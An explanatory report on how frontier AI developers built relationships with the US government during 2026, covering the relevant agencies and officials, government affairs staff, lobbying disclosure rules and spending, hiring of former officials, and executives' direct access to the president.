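# How AI companies build relationships with the US government: Washington staff, access and trust

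## Who decides on AI in Washington, and what each side wants

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell software to federal agencies, need federal licenses for some of their business abroad, and have technical knowledge that officials often cannot get elsewhere. They employ government affairs staff to deal with officials and legislators, and their chief executives also go to Washington. No single agency regulates AI in the United States. Several offices each hold some power over the companies, the boundaries between those offices are unsettled, and many of the people in charge changed during 2026.

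Access, influence and trust are distinct, and a company can have one without the others. Access is the ability to get a meeting or call with someone who can make or shape a decision. Influence is a change in what government does that would not have happened without the company's effort. Trust is an official's willingness to rely on a company's word or conduct before being able to check it. For example, while the Commerce Department is drafting a rule on exporting AI chips, a chief executive may get half an hour with the secretary, who doubts everything the executive says and changes nothing. That company has only access. Another company, which nobody in the department will meet, may publish a calculation showing that one threshold in the draft is unworkable. If an official checks the arithmetic and moves the threshold, that company has influence without access or trust. A third company may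 have only the trust of the department's engineers, who accept its test results because its earlier results held up, but who have no say over the rule, while nobody who does will talk to the company.

Reporters mostly see access, because meetings are recorded in calendars and photographs. Influence is harder to establish, because showing it requires knowing what the government would have done anyway. Trust usually can't be seen until an official has to act before the facts are known.

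### Who can help or hurt a developer

The Commerce Department has the strongest tool, export controls, which require a company to get a government license before certain technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and required licenses for five more countries. It used an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking comments. A company that wants to shape such a rule has to reach the drafters before publication, so access matters more than in ordinary rulemaking. Export controls can also apply to a developer's own models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick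 imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models were taken down.

Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with the companies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," and Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026) reported that he ordered federal agencies on September 29 to make the switch. The center has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling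 in. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

It is unclear who directs the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center attention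 and money. Developers can no longer assume that good relations with the testers at Commerce will settle what happens to a test result.

Within the White House, the chief of staff controls much of what reaches the president and can make quarreling departments settle on one position. Accounts differ on how far Susie Wiles, who held the job until November, did this for AI. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, which would mean since about March, but in June Axios described Wiles as not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy. Either way, Wiles could connect officials with AI companies. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos might do to the financial sector, Wiles helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

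The White House policy offices work at a lower level. Kratsios's office handles science and technology. The National Economic Council matters to developers mainly because one of its officials, Ryan Baasch, has worked on preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). That makes the director a natural contact for a company whose model can find or exploit software flaws, though the director has no power to license or ban a model.

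Treasury plays a larger role in AI than its formal responsibilities suggest. It does not oversee AI testing, but it has close ties to the banks, which have much to lose from AI-assisted hacking. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, Treasury Secretary Bessent was the point of contact. One anonymous source told Axios that the private sector and critical infrastructure operators trust Bessent as "a sober actor." Another contrasted him with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who openly dislikes Anthropic.

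The Pentagon has power over AI companies as a very large customer. It can award or withhold contracts, and it can issue a supply-chain risk designation, which declares a supplier a security risk and bars it from certain federal work. Neither the Pentagon nor its codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), can license a commercial model. The NSA can offer classified knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing, and its technical judgment influences the officials who do decide.

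Congress writes the laws, sets the budgets, confirms the nominees and can put pressure on cabinet secretaries. In November Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that America could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls," according to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Such letters are easy to ignore when they come from the minority party, but they will be harder to ignore from January 2027. Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterms, so Democrats will chair the committees and decide on hearings and subpoenas.

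The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and serves as the administration's "AI czar." *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as co-leader with Clayton. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists Ferguson only as a member, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Xinhua, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists more senior officials: Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles.

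The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities, according to a Journal passage quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Counting from early October, the report would be due around the end of January. Its subjects include how organizations report data breaches, hacks and other security incidents, and how the government responds to emergencies. None of these accounts mentions a power to license or ban anything. The force matters to developers because of who sits on it and what it may recommend.

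### Contacts leave when people do

Until early 2026, a company that wanted to discuss AI with the White House could start with David Sacks or Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures whom Axios described as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Sacks then left for an outside advisory council, and by mid-June Krishnan was about to leave too. Influence passed to Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles, none of whom is a technologist. A company that had spent a year explaining itself to Sacks and Krishnan still had Baasch, whom people described as continuing their work, but it had to start over with nearly everyone else.

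A contact can also become more valuable quickly, as Lutnick did. Sources told Axios that the commerce secretary had once been thought to be on the way out, for straying off message on television and lacking a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. The Anthropic dispute changed that within a week. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official said. A government affairs team that had written Lutnick off in the spring would have misjudged his importance in June.

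The departures also left rivals in place. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent's side thought the cyber director had moved too slowly. For a company this is awkward in a practical way, since a call to one official can look like a snub to the other. (A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.)

By December the June map was also out of date. Trump announced on November 6 that Stephen Miller, who has worked mostly on immigration policy, would replace Wiles on November 9 (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Cairncross was the next to leave. The public explanation, according to *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), was that leaving in November gave Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate. Matishak relayed a less flattering account, in which Miller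 pushed for him to leave, arguing that he lacked the credentials.

Even the acting director changed. On November 20, Matishak identified Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Three days later, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Clayton would be acting director instead. Davies, now Trump's choice for the permanent job, would serve as a senior adviser while she awaited Senate confirmation.

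| Office | Mid-June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House chief of staff | Susie Wiles | Stephen Miller |
| White House lead on AI | David Sacks (stepping back) and Sriram Krishnan (about to leave) | Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence |
| National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross | Clayton (acting), until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies |
| Commerce | Howard Lutnick | Howard Lutnick |
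| CAISI | Chris Fall | No permanent director |
| Treasury | Scott Bessent | Scott Bessent |
| Defense | Pete Hegseth | Pete Hegseth |
| Congress | Republican control | Republican control until January 2027 |

Clayton now appears in two rows and leads the task force, which makes things simpler for companies that can reach the intelligence director and harder for the others. This arrangement may not last. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports, citing a senior official, that Clayton intends to hold the cyber post only until Davies is in place.

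### What each side wants

Companies want government contracts for the revenue and because having the government as a customer reassures private customers. They also want to release models without being ordered to stop at the last minute. That worry grew in June, when Commerce took action against Anthropic that Axios said amounted to a licensing regime that might later reach other developers. Export rules determine where companies can sell and where they can build data centers. Many in the industry also want a single federal law instead of separate rules in each state. Sacks, Krishnan and Baasch all pushed for preemption, but two of the three have left. From January, any such bill will need Democratic support to pass Congress.

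During 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, even though the center examines OpenAI's products. A plausible reason is that one competent tester is easier to deal with than several worried departments. By November the center still had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, so the request had had little visible effect.

Officials most want early warning. They would rather hear about a dangerous flaw from the company that made the model than from its business partner, a newspaper or a foreign government. They also want someone to explain what the flaw means, because the government is short of people who can work it out without help. The cyber director's office has shrunk during Trump's second term, and it lost more technical expertise when Cairncross's policy chief, Thomas Lind, left.

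Officials want to avoid surprises because they have to answer questions in public. On Sunday, November 22, Clayton appeared on three television programs to explain a run of technology outages, which the administration said were unrelated to one another, and declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Officials facing interviews like these want the facts the night before. They also want a contact at the company who will answer the phone and has the authority to agree to a request, since an employee who must first consult headquarters is of little use in an emergency.

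Companies have the same complaint about the government. A former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team. A former official at CISA, the federal cyber defense agency, said that as a result, "in some ways the admin will cede the narrative back to the companies." This can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public, even if nobody acts in bad faith, because officials who cannot check a claim themselves have to rely on someone else.

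The administration's main safety arrangement with the industry already depends on this. In late September, Trump had the heads of leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House, under which they would largely police themselves. The accord has no legal force, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### What the law counts as lobbying

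Public records show only part of this contact. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, defines a lobbying contact as a communication with a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules, executive orders, federal programs, contracts, licenses or Senate-confirmed nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior or political appointees elsewhere, but not most career civil servants. An employee counts as a lobbyist after making more than one such contact and spending at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying, including preparation, over three months. A company with an in-house lobbyist must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register once it expects more than $3,500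 in lobbying income from one client. Each quarter, registrants report how much they spent or earned, to the nearest $10,000. They also list the issues and bills, the lobbyists' names, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Twice a year, registrants and their lobbyists also report certain political contributions. The reports omit who met which official and what anyone asked for. A chief executive who sees the president four times a year will usually fall below the 20 percent threshold, and an engineer who explains a model's weaknesses to a career tester at CAISI is normally not making a lobbying contact.

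## Washington staff, lobbyists and former officials

Only a few of the people who deal with Washington for a frontier developer are registered lobbyists. Anthropic listed seven lobbyists in each of the first two quarters of 2026. It also employs people who write policy positions, organize allied groups, prepare executives for meetings and manage political donations. These employees must register only if they contact officials themselves and spend enough of their time on it.

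### What government affairs staff do

Job advertisements are good evidence of what companies want from these employees, though not of how well the employees do it. If a Senate committee is drafting a bill that would make AI developers report security incidents within 24 hours, for example, a company's staff first have to learn who will decide what goes into it. That may be a senator, but it is often a committee aide little known outside Congress. Relationships with such people tend to run along party lines, and companies hire accordingly. In *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, OpenAI seeks someone with at least eight years' experience of working with Republicans in the federal government, and with experience of the Commerce, Judiciary or Appropriations committees. It offers $252,000 to $280,000 a year plus equity. Anthropic has advertised a post for someone to build relationships with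 House Democrats and "identify targets." OpenAI advertised a separate post covering the executive branch in February, *US Executive Branch Lead, Global Affairs* (2026).

Next, someone has to explain to the aide what the company knows, such as how long engineers need to establish that an incident happened. OpenAI's congressional lead helps with meetings, briefings and hearings, and prepares the company's leaders for their own talks with officials. Colleagues usually provide the content. According to Anthropic's advertisement for a *Policy Campaign Manager*, two teams, Central Policy and Product Public Policy, supply the positions, talking points, one-page summaries and technical briefings that others take to officials.

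Staff also try to change the draft. On the incident bill, they might ask for 72 hours instead of 24, or for a narrower definition of an incident. They can ask directly or through a trade association, which writes on behalf of many companies. When an association sends its members a draft letter or position paper, Anthropic's campaign manager collects comments from the policy and legal teams and sends them back. The manager also proposes papers to the associations and recruits other members to support them. A letter that officials receive from "the industry" may therefore have started with one company.

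Information also has to get back to headquarters, for example if the aide replies that 72 hours is too long because hospitals would be exposed in the meantime. The advertisements are vaguer about this. OpenAI writes that its Global Affairs team makes sure "insights from policymakers inform our work," but doesn't explain how. It is more specific about an external affairs associate, who turns feedback into something internal teams can act on, but that feedback comes from civil society groups, not officials.

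Anthropic's campaign manager runs the internal process for replying to formal inquiries from Congress, state attorneys general and other government bodies, and coordinates the rapid response to new proposals. But the manager doesn't decide what the company will agree to, and Anthropic is looking for someone who can get things done across several teams "without direct authority." That may be enough for a letter due in three weeks, but an official who needs a yes or no the same evening has to reach someone more senior. It therefore matters how many layers of management separate the Washington office from the people who can commit the company.

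### Anthropic's program for the 2028 election

Anthropic is also preparing to approach people who may not hold office until 2029. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new job, political programs lead, responsible for building a "presidential engagement program." The lead will work out who is likely to run in each party, offer candidates and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms," and prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations. The lead will also plan for the party platforms, the conventions and the transition, the weeks in which a president-elect's team chooses appointees and early policies. Someone who knows the advisers by then won't have to start over in January, the way companies had to when Sacks and Krishnan left.

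Bruce Freed, who heads the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that companies normally deal with campaigns through their government affairs staff. Freed had not seen a program this formal, and read it as an effort "aimed at shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight." Staving off regulation would be at odds with Anthropic's public support for it, but the aim of shaping regulation is hard to dispute, since the company wants candidates to understand "the case for governing it well." Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, saw the program as simply an early start on relationships with whoever will be in the White House in 2029.

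The offer of education is less neutral than it sounds, because the same lead will run Anthropic's political funding program. In April the company had already advertised for a *Political Programs Manager* (2026) to manage AnthroPAC, its employee-funded political action committee, and its other political giving. A candidate who accepts a briefing will probably know that the people arranging it also have a say over donations.

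Little of this will appear in lobbying reports. Briefing a governor or former official who is running for president is not a lobbying contact, because the candidate is not a covered official, though briefing a sitting senator who is running could be.

### How the companies organize their teams

Anthropic built its Washington operation quickly. According to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then head of policy, said in 2025 that the company would double its Washington staff and open an office there in 2026 because it had outgrown its coworking space. The plan covered product and trust-and-safety staff as well as policy staff. In March 2026 the company announced a larger policy team. Sarah Heck, who now leads public policy, came from the payments company Stripe and had earlier worked on entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at President Obama's National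 Security Council, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. Heck took part in the June talks over the models that Anthropic had to take offline.

In August Anthropic put a more senior person in charge of relations with governments, appointing Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice who had led the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. He manages relations with the US government and reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Below him, Anthropic has advertised for a federal affairs director to run its work with Congress, the White House and the agencies, alongside a head of government relations for North America.

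OpenAI's chief global affairs officer is Chris Lehane, a longtime political operative who approaches legislation much like an election campaign. Lehane told Axios that politicians say they lead but typically "follow where the voters are." OpenAI has therefore worked extensively in the states, where Lehane thinks bills have a better chance than in Congress. He calls this strategy "reverse federalism" because if a few large states adopt similar rules, companies will have something close to a national standard without waiting for a federal law.

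OpenAI is staffing that strategy with people who have ties to both parties. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, named three new hires in September:

- Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, was chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House.
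- Thomas MacLellan, who leads on state cyber defense, comes from the security industry and the National Governors Association.

Curi writes that OpenAI has already "successfully influenced" AI transparency laws in California and New York. Other companies and groups also lobbied on these laws, so it is hard to know how different the laws would have been without OpenAI.

Much less is public about how Google, Meta and xAI organize this work. Google and Meta have lobbied Washington for many years on privacy, competition and copyright, and the same departments handle most of their AI lobbying. At Meta, Joel Kaplan, a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, took over global affairs in January 2025. Almost nothing is public about the Washington staff of xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, deals with the president personally, so the size of its staff may be a poor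 guide to its access.

### Hired firms

Companies also pay outside lobbying firms, which work for many clients and file their own reports. A firm can supply a relationship that the in-house team lacks, and the company can drop the firm when that relationship stops being useful. Anthropic hired three new firms around the turn of 2026, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*. One of them, Avenue Solutions, has mostly health care clients, and Anthropic was launching a health care product at the time. Anthropic later paid Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump. OpenAI has used the large law firms DLA Piper and Akin Gump as well as the lobbying firm Miller Strategies.

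In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million and OpenAI paid them $660,000, according to Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include what it pays outside firms in the total it reports, so these payments should already be included in Anthropic's total of $3.53 million and OpenAI's of $2.22 million. If both companies followed that rule, outside firms received about 44 percent of Anthropic's lobbying money and 30 percent of OpenAI's.

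The wider market is hard to measure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so that figure may include the whole fee from a client that paid for help on both AI and taxes. It also leaves out undisclosed fees. For example, the defense company TurbineOne gets advice on its AI messaging from Forbes Tate, which doesn't disclose the fees because it isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Its definition of AI issues includes data centers and self-driving vehicles, and it counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who works on nothing else.

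### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on lobbying

Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending grew more than fivefold and OpenAI's roughly doubled. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from the filings database LegiList, the lobbying tracker Legis1, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which gives an annual total of $3.1 million. That total leaves about $1.7 million for the second and fourth quarters together. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from the anonymous research site Ithildin, and the fourth-quarter figure is the site's running total minus the other quarters. Quartz (2026) gives both companies' figures for the second quarter of 2026.

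| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April–June 2025 | About $1.7 million, including October–December | $620,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.01 million | $920,000 |
| October–December 2025 | Included in April–June | About $890,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million, including OpenAI and Nvidia | Included under Anthropic |

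The third-quarter figure for 2026 comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO found that the two developers and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 23 percent more on lobbying than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

Larger technology companies still spend more. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta reported spending $7.1 million on lobbying and Google reported $2.9 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Meta's spending fell to $5.99 million and Google's rose to $3.57 million. These totals include lobbying on children's online safety, copyright, privacy and many other issues, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much was spent on AI.

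Anthropic lobbies for stricter export controls and for a federal law requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore too sweeping when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." The totals show how much a company spent but not what it asked for. They also don't show whether the money changes decisions, a question political scientists have studied in other industries.

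### What a lobbying report reveals

On April 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter, when it fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It sorted the work into three areas: the computer industry, science and technology, and defense. Under each it listed almost the same long set of issues, ranging from specific bills, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, to topics as broad as "Artificial Intelligence and National Security."

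One entry covers AI procurement, procurement by the "DOW" (Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department), supply-chain risk and acceptable use policy. These topics match the Pentagon dispute almost exactly, but Anthropic listed only the House, the Senate and the White House Office as bodies it contacted, not the Pentagon.

Anthropic and the Pentagon may still have been talking. Companies have to list only the bodies that their registered lobbyists contacted, so talks that executives, lawyers or sales staff hold with an agency can go unrecorded. The lobbying report shows that Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to Congress and the White House, but nothing about its dealings with the Pentagon itself.

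The report also leaves out most of the lobbyists' careers. Three of the seven were new, and for them Anthropic listed earlier government posts:

- Anthony Cimino, who filed the report, worked for the House Financial Services Committee.
- Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, for more than a decade and then for President Biden as a liaison to the Senate.
- Justin Maturo had been deputy chief of staff to a House Democrat until January 2026.

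The space for past government posts is blank beside the other four names, but Mary Croghan had worked for two House committees, and Jared Powell for Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. Companies have to give a lobbyist's past posts only when they first list that person, so a reader has to find the older report to see them.

Anthropic's next quarterly *Lobbying Report* (2026), covering April to June, lists the same seven lobbyists but adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to their contacts. Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and Treasury was heavily involved in the argument about the company's models. The report gives no dates for the contacts, so it does not show whether the lobbyists first contacted Commerce before or after the controls. Anthropic also listed several new bills, including two on military uses of AI, without saying whether it supported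 them. The Pentagon was still not among the listed contacts.

### Hiring people from government

Many AI company employees who are not registered lobbyists also have government experience. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes this kind of hiring, counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who had gone to the AI industry. Among AI companies, OpenAI had the most with 22, followed by Anthropic with 14 and Meta with 9. At OpenAI, Sasha Baker, formerly of the Defense Department and the National Security Council, works on national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, another former defense official, runs national security partnerships with the government. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra and two others from Biden's National Security Council. Joel Meyer, who had held several senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian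 federal agencies.

Washington staff, lobbyists and former officials are useful to AI companies for different reasons. A former Senate aide knows which of a senator's staff will read a memo, and a former head of a procurement office knows why a contract is stuck. Others do little that resembles lobbying. James Baker, who led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for ten years, now studies AI's effects on US institutions and competition with China for Anthropic (Washington Technology, *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies.

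In 2026 both companies also recruited from the Trump administrations. The Chinese news agency Cailian counted at least two such appointments at Anthropic that year and at least three at OpenAI (*美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战*, October 9, 2026).

Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) described the appointment in the context of a public quarrel in which Sacks had accused Clark of "fearmongering." A director helps oversee the whole company and has no duty to contact officials, but having a former Trump aide on the board signals to Republicans that the company is not simply a Democratic one. The appointment did not prevent the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

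The other is Sihao Huang, who led the AI team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before joining in September to lead strategy on computing power. Huang had coordinated work on national security and semiconductors, subjects that Anthropic's lobbyists also deal with.

The only OpenAI recruit Cailian named was Thomas Lind, who had been responsible for AI policy in the National Cyber Director's office and now works on cybersecurity and strategic risk in OpenAI's national security policy team. Another recruit is very probably Dean Ball, who helped shape the administration's early AI policy. He announced his move to OpenAI in June, in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls Ball the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball leads a new OpenAI team, Strategic Futures,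 which works on policy for the most advanced models and on the company's governance. Cailian did not name a third person, but mentioned "special projects" among the recruits' duties.

The counts of 14 Biden officials and two Trump officials at Anthropic are not comparable. The Revolving Door Project counted everyone it could find from a finished administration, while Cailian gave a minimum for a single year, when most Trump appointees were still in their jobs. Even so, when Anthropic needed help in the White House, it had much more experience with the Democrats than with the party in power. Those Democratic ties will be more useful in the new Congress.

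Michelle Nie Duncan, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Cailian's article that the companies knew the administration could hurt them in many ways, and that Anthropic's troubles had shown the benefit of good relations with the White House. Officials also have reasons to join the companies. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make early employees rich, and Duncan thought that people who wanted to shape how AI is governed often had more influence inside a lab than in government.

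### What former officials may not do

The main restriction on former officials is a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It limits their contacts with the government on behalf of a new employer when they are trying to influence a decision.

| Former official | What the law forbids | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive branch employee | Contacting the government about a specific contract, license, lawsuit or similar matter that they worked on | Permanently |
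| Any executive branch employee | The same, for matters pending under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | Contacting their former agency about any matter | One year |
| Cabinet secretaries and the president's most senior aides | Contacting their former agency, or top appointees anywhere in the executive branch | Two years |
| Senators | Contacting anyone in Congress | Two years |
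| House members | Contacting anyone in Congress | One year |
| Highly paid Senate staff | Contacting any senator or Senate employee | One year |
| Highly paid staff in a House member's office | Contacting that member or the member's staff | One year |

The permanent ban covers matters that involve particular parties, such as one company's license application, but not general policy. Someone who helped write the government's AI strategy can therefore discuss it with officials on behalf of a new employer once any one-year or two-year ban has expired.

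Liddell left the White House in January 2021, so the time-limited bans ended for him years before the Anthropic appointment. Huang and Lind left much more recently. The one-year ban may apply to them, depending on their rank and pay in government, which none of the reporting gives. If it does, it covers the whole Executive Office of the President, which the law treats as a single agency for this purpose. A senior employee of the science office or the cyber director's office could not lobby either office, or the rest of the president's staff, for a year after leaving.

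The rules for House staff are much looser. Maturo was listed as an Anthropic lobbyist within three months of leaving a House office. The law barred him from lobbying his former boss and that office's staff for a year, but only if he had earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. Either way, he could lobby the other 434 House offices immediately.

Presidents can add stricter rules through an ethics pledge. Trump's first-term appointees promised not to lobby their former agencies for five years, but he released them from the pledge on the last day of that term. He rescinded Biden's pledge when he returned to office in January 2025. The Pentagon has a tougher rule for generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank, who may not lobby the department or help others do so behind the scenes for one or two years after leaving.

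Most other former officials can help behind the scenes from their first day. Even if the one-year ban applies to Lind, he can tell colleagues at OpenAI who in the cyber director's office handles a question, what worries that person and which arguments have already failed, and a colleague can then contact the office. This advice goes out of date as people leave, and by the end of November Lind's former boss, Cairncross, had left the office too.

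## Executives with political access: meetings, donations and public statements

Chief executives and founders can telephone a cabinet secretary directly and make commitments during the call. Suppose the Treasury secretary hears on a Friday that a new model may help criminals break into bank payment systems, and wants the developer to hold back one feature for two weeks. A government affairs employee can explain the problem to the secretary's staff but has to ask headquarters about the feature, whereas a chief executive can agree immediately. A call from a chief executive also shows that the company takes the matter seriously, because chief executives call much less often than staff do.

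The drawback is that the relationship then depends on one person. A secretary who dislikes the chief executive's manner, politics or latest interview may stop taking his or her calls, and hiring a better lobbyist won't fix that. Another founder can sometimes take over some of the communication, as Tom Brown did for Anthropic during the June 2026 emergency that took two of its models offline.

Calls from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI may have shortened the time the government gets to test new models. On October 5, 2026, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Bessent, Lutnick and other officials how far the industry had shaped Trump's AI policy, according to 李 in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. In May the National Cyber Director's office had drafted a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with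 a limited set of users. Under the draft, the government could have blocked models it found too dangerous. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that the plan became voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Zuckerberg and Musk then reportedly took their concerns to Trump, and the testing window fell from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order in June.

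The sequence fits the senators' suspicion but doesn't prove it, since officials may have had their own reasons to prefer a shorter window. Warren and Blumenthal asked for evidence that could settle the question: the successive drafts, records of meetings with the companies, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire.

### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly opposed Trump in 2016. On January 21, 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, Altman joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers over four years. The money was private and the companies had started planning before the inauguration, so the event is weak evidence that Altman had changed any policy. But it gave the president a very large investment to announce and made Altman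 a familiar figure in the White House.

Musk had a much stronger claim on Trump's attention. He was the president's biggest donor, having spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, and he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and spending. He was also suing OpenAI, a competitor he had co-founded. Within hours of the Stargate announcement, Musk wrote that its backers didn't have the money, but Trump stood by the project.

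In June 2025 Musk and Trump fell out in public over a tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies. On September 4 Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders. Fortune (2025) counted 33 of them, including Altman and Zuckerberg but not Musk. The guests took turns praising the president, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025).

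The quarrel also affected people around Musk, though how much is unclear. Trump had chosen Jared Isaacman, a Musk ally, to lead NASA, then withdrew the nomination because Isaacman was "totally a Democrat," according to Value the Markets' *Trump hosts tech titans — but not Musk — at White House*. Isaacman still came to the September dinner. In November 2025 Trump nominated him again, and Musk was back at a White House dinner that month.

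Musk's companies did better during his feud with President Trump than his invitations would suggest. In July 2025, weeks after Trump threatened their contracts, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The military apparently still wanted several suppliers despite the president's feud with one owner.

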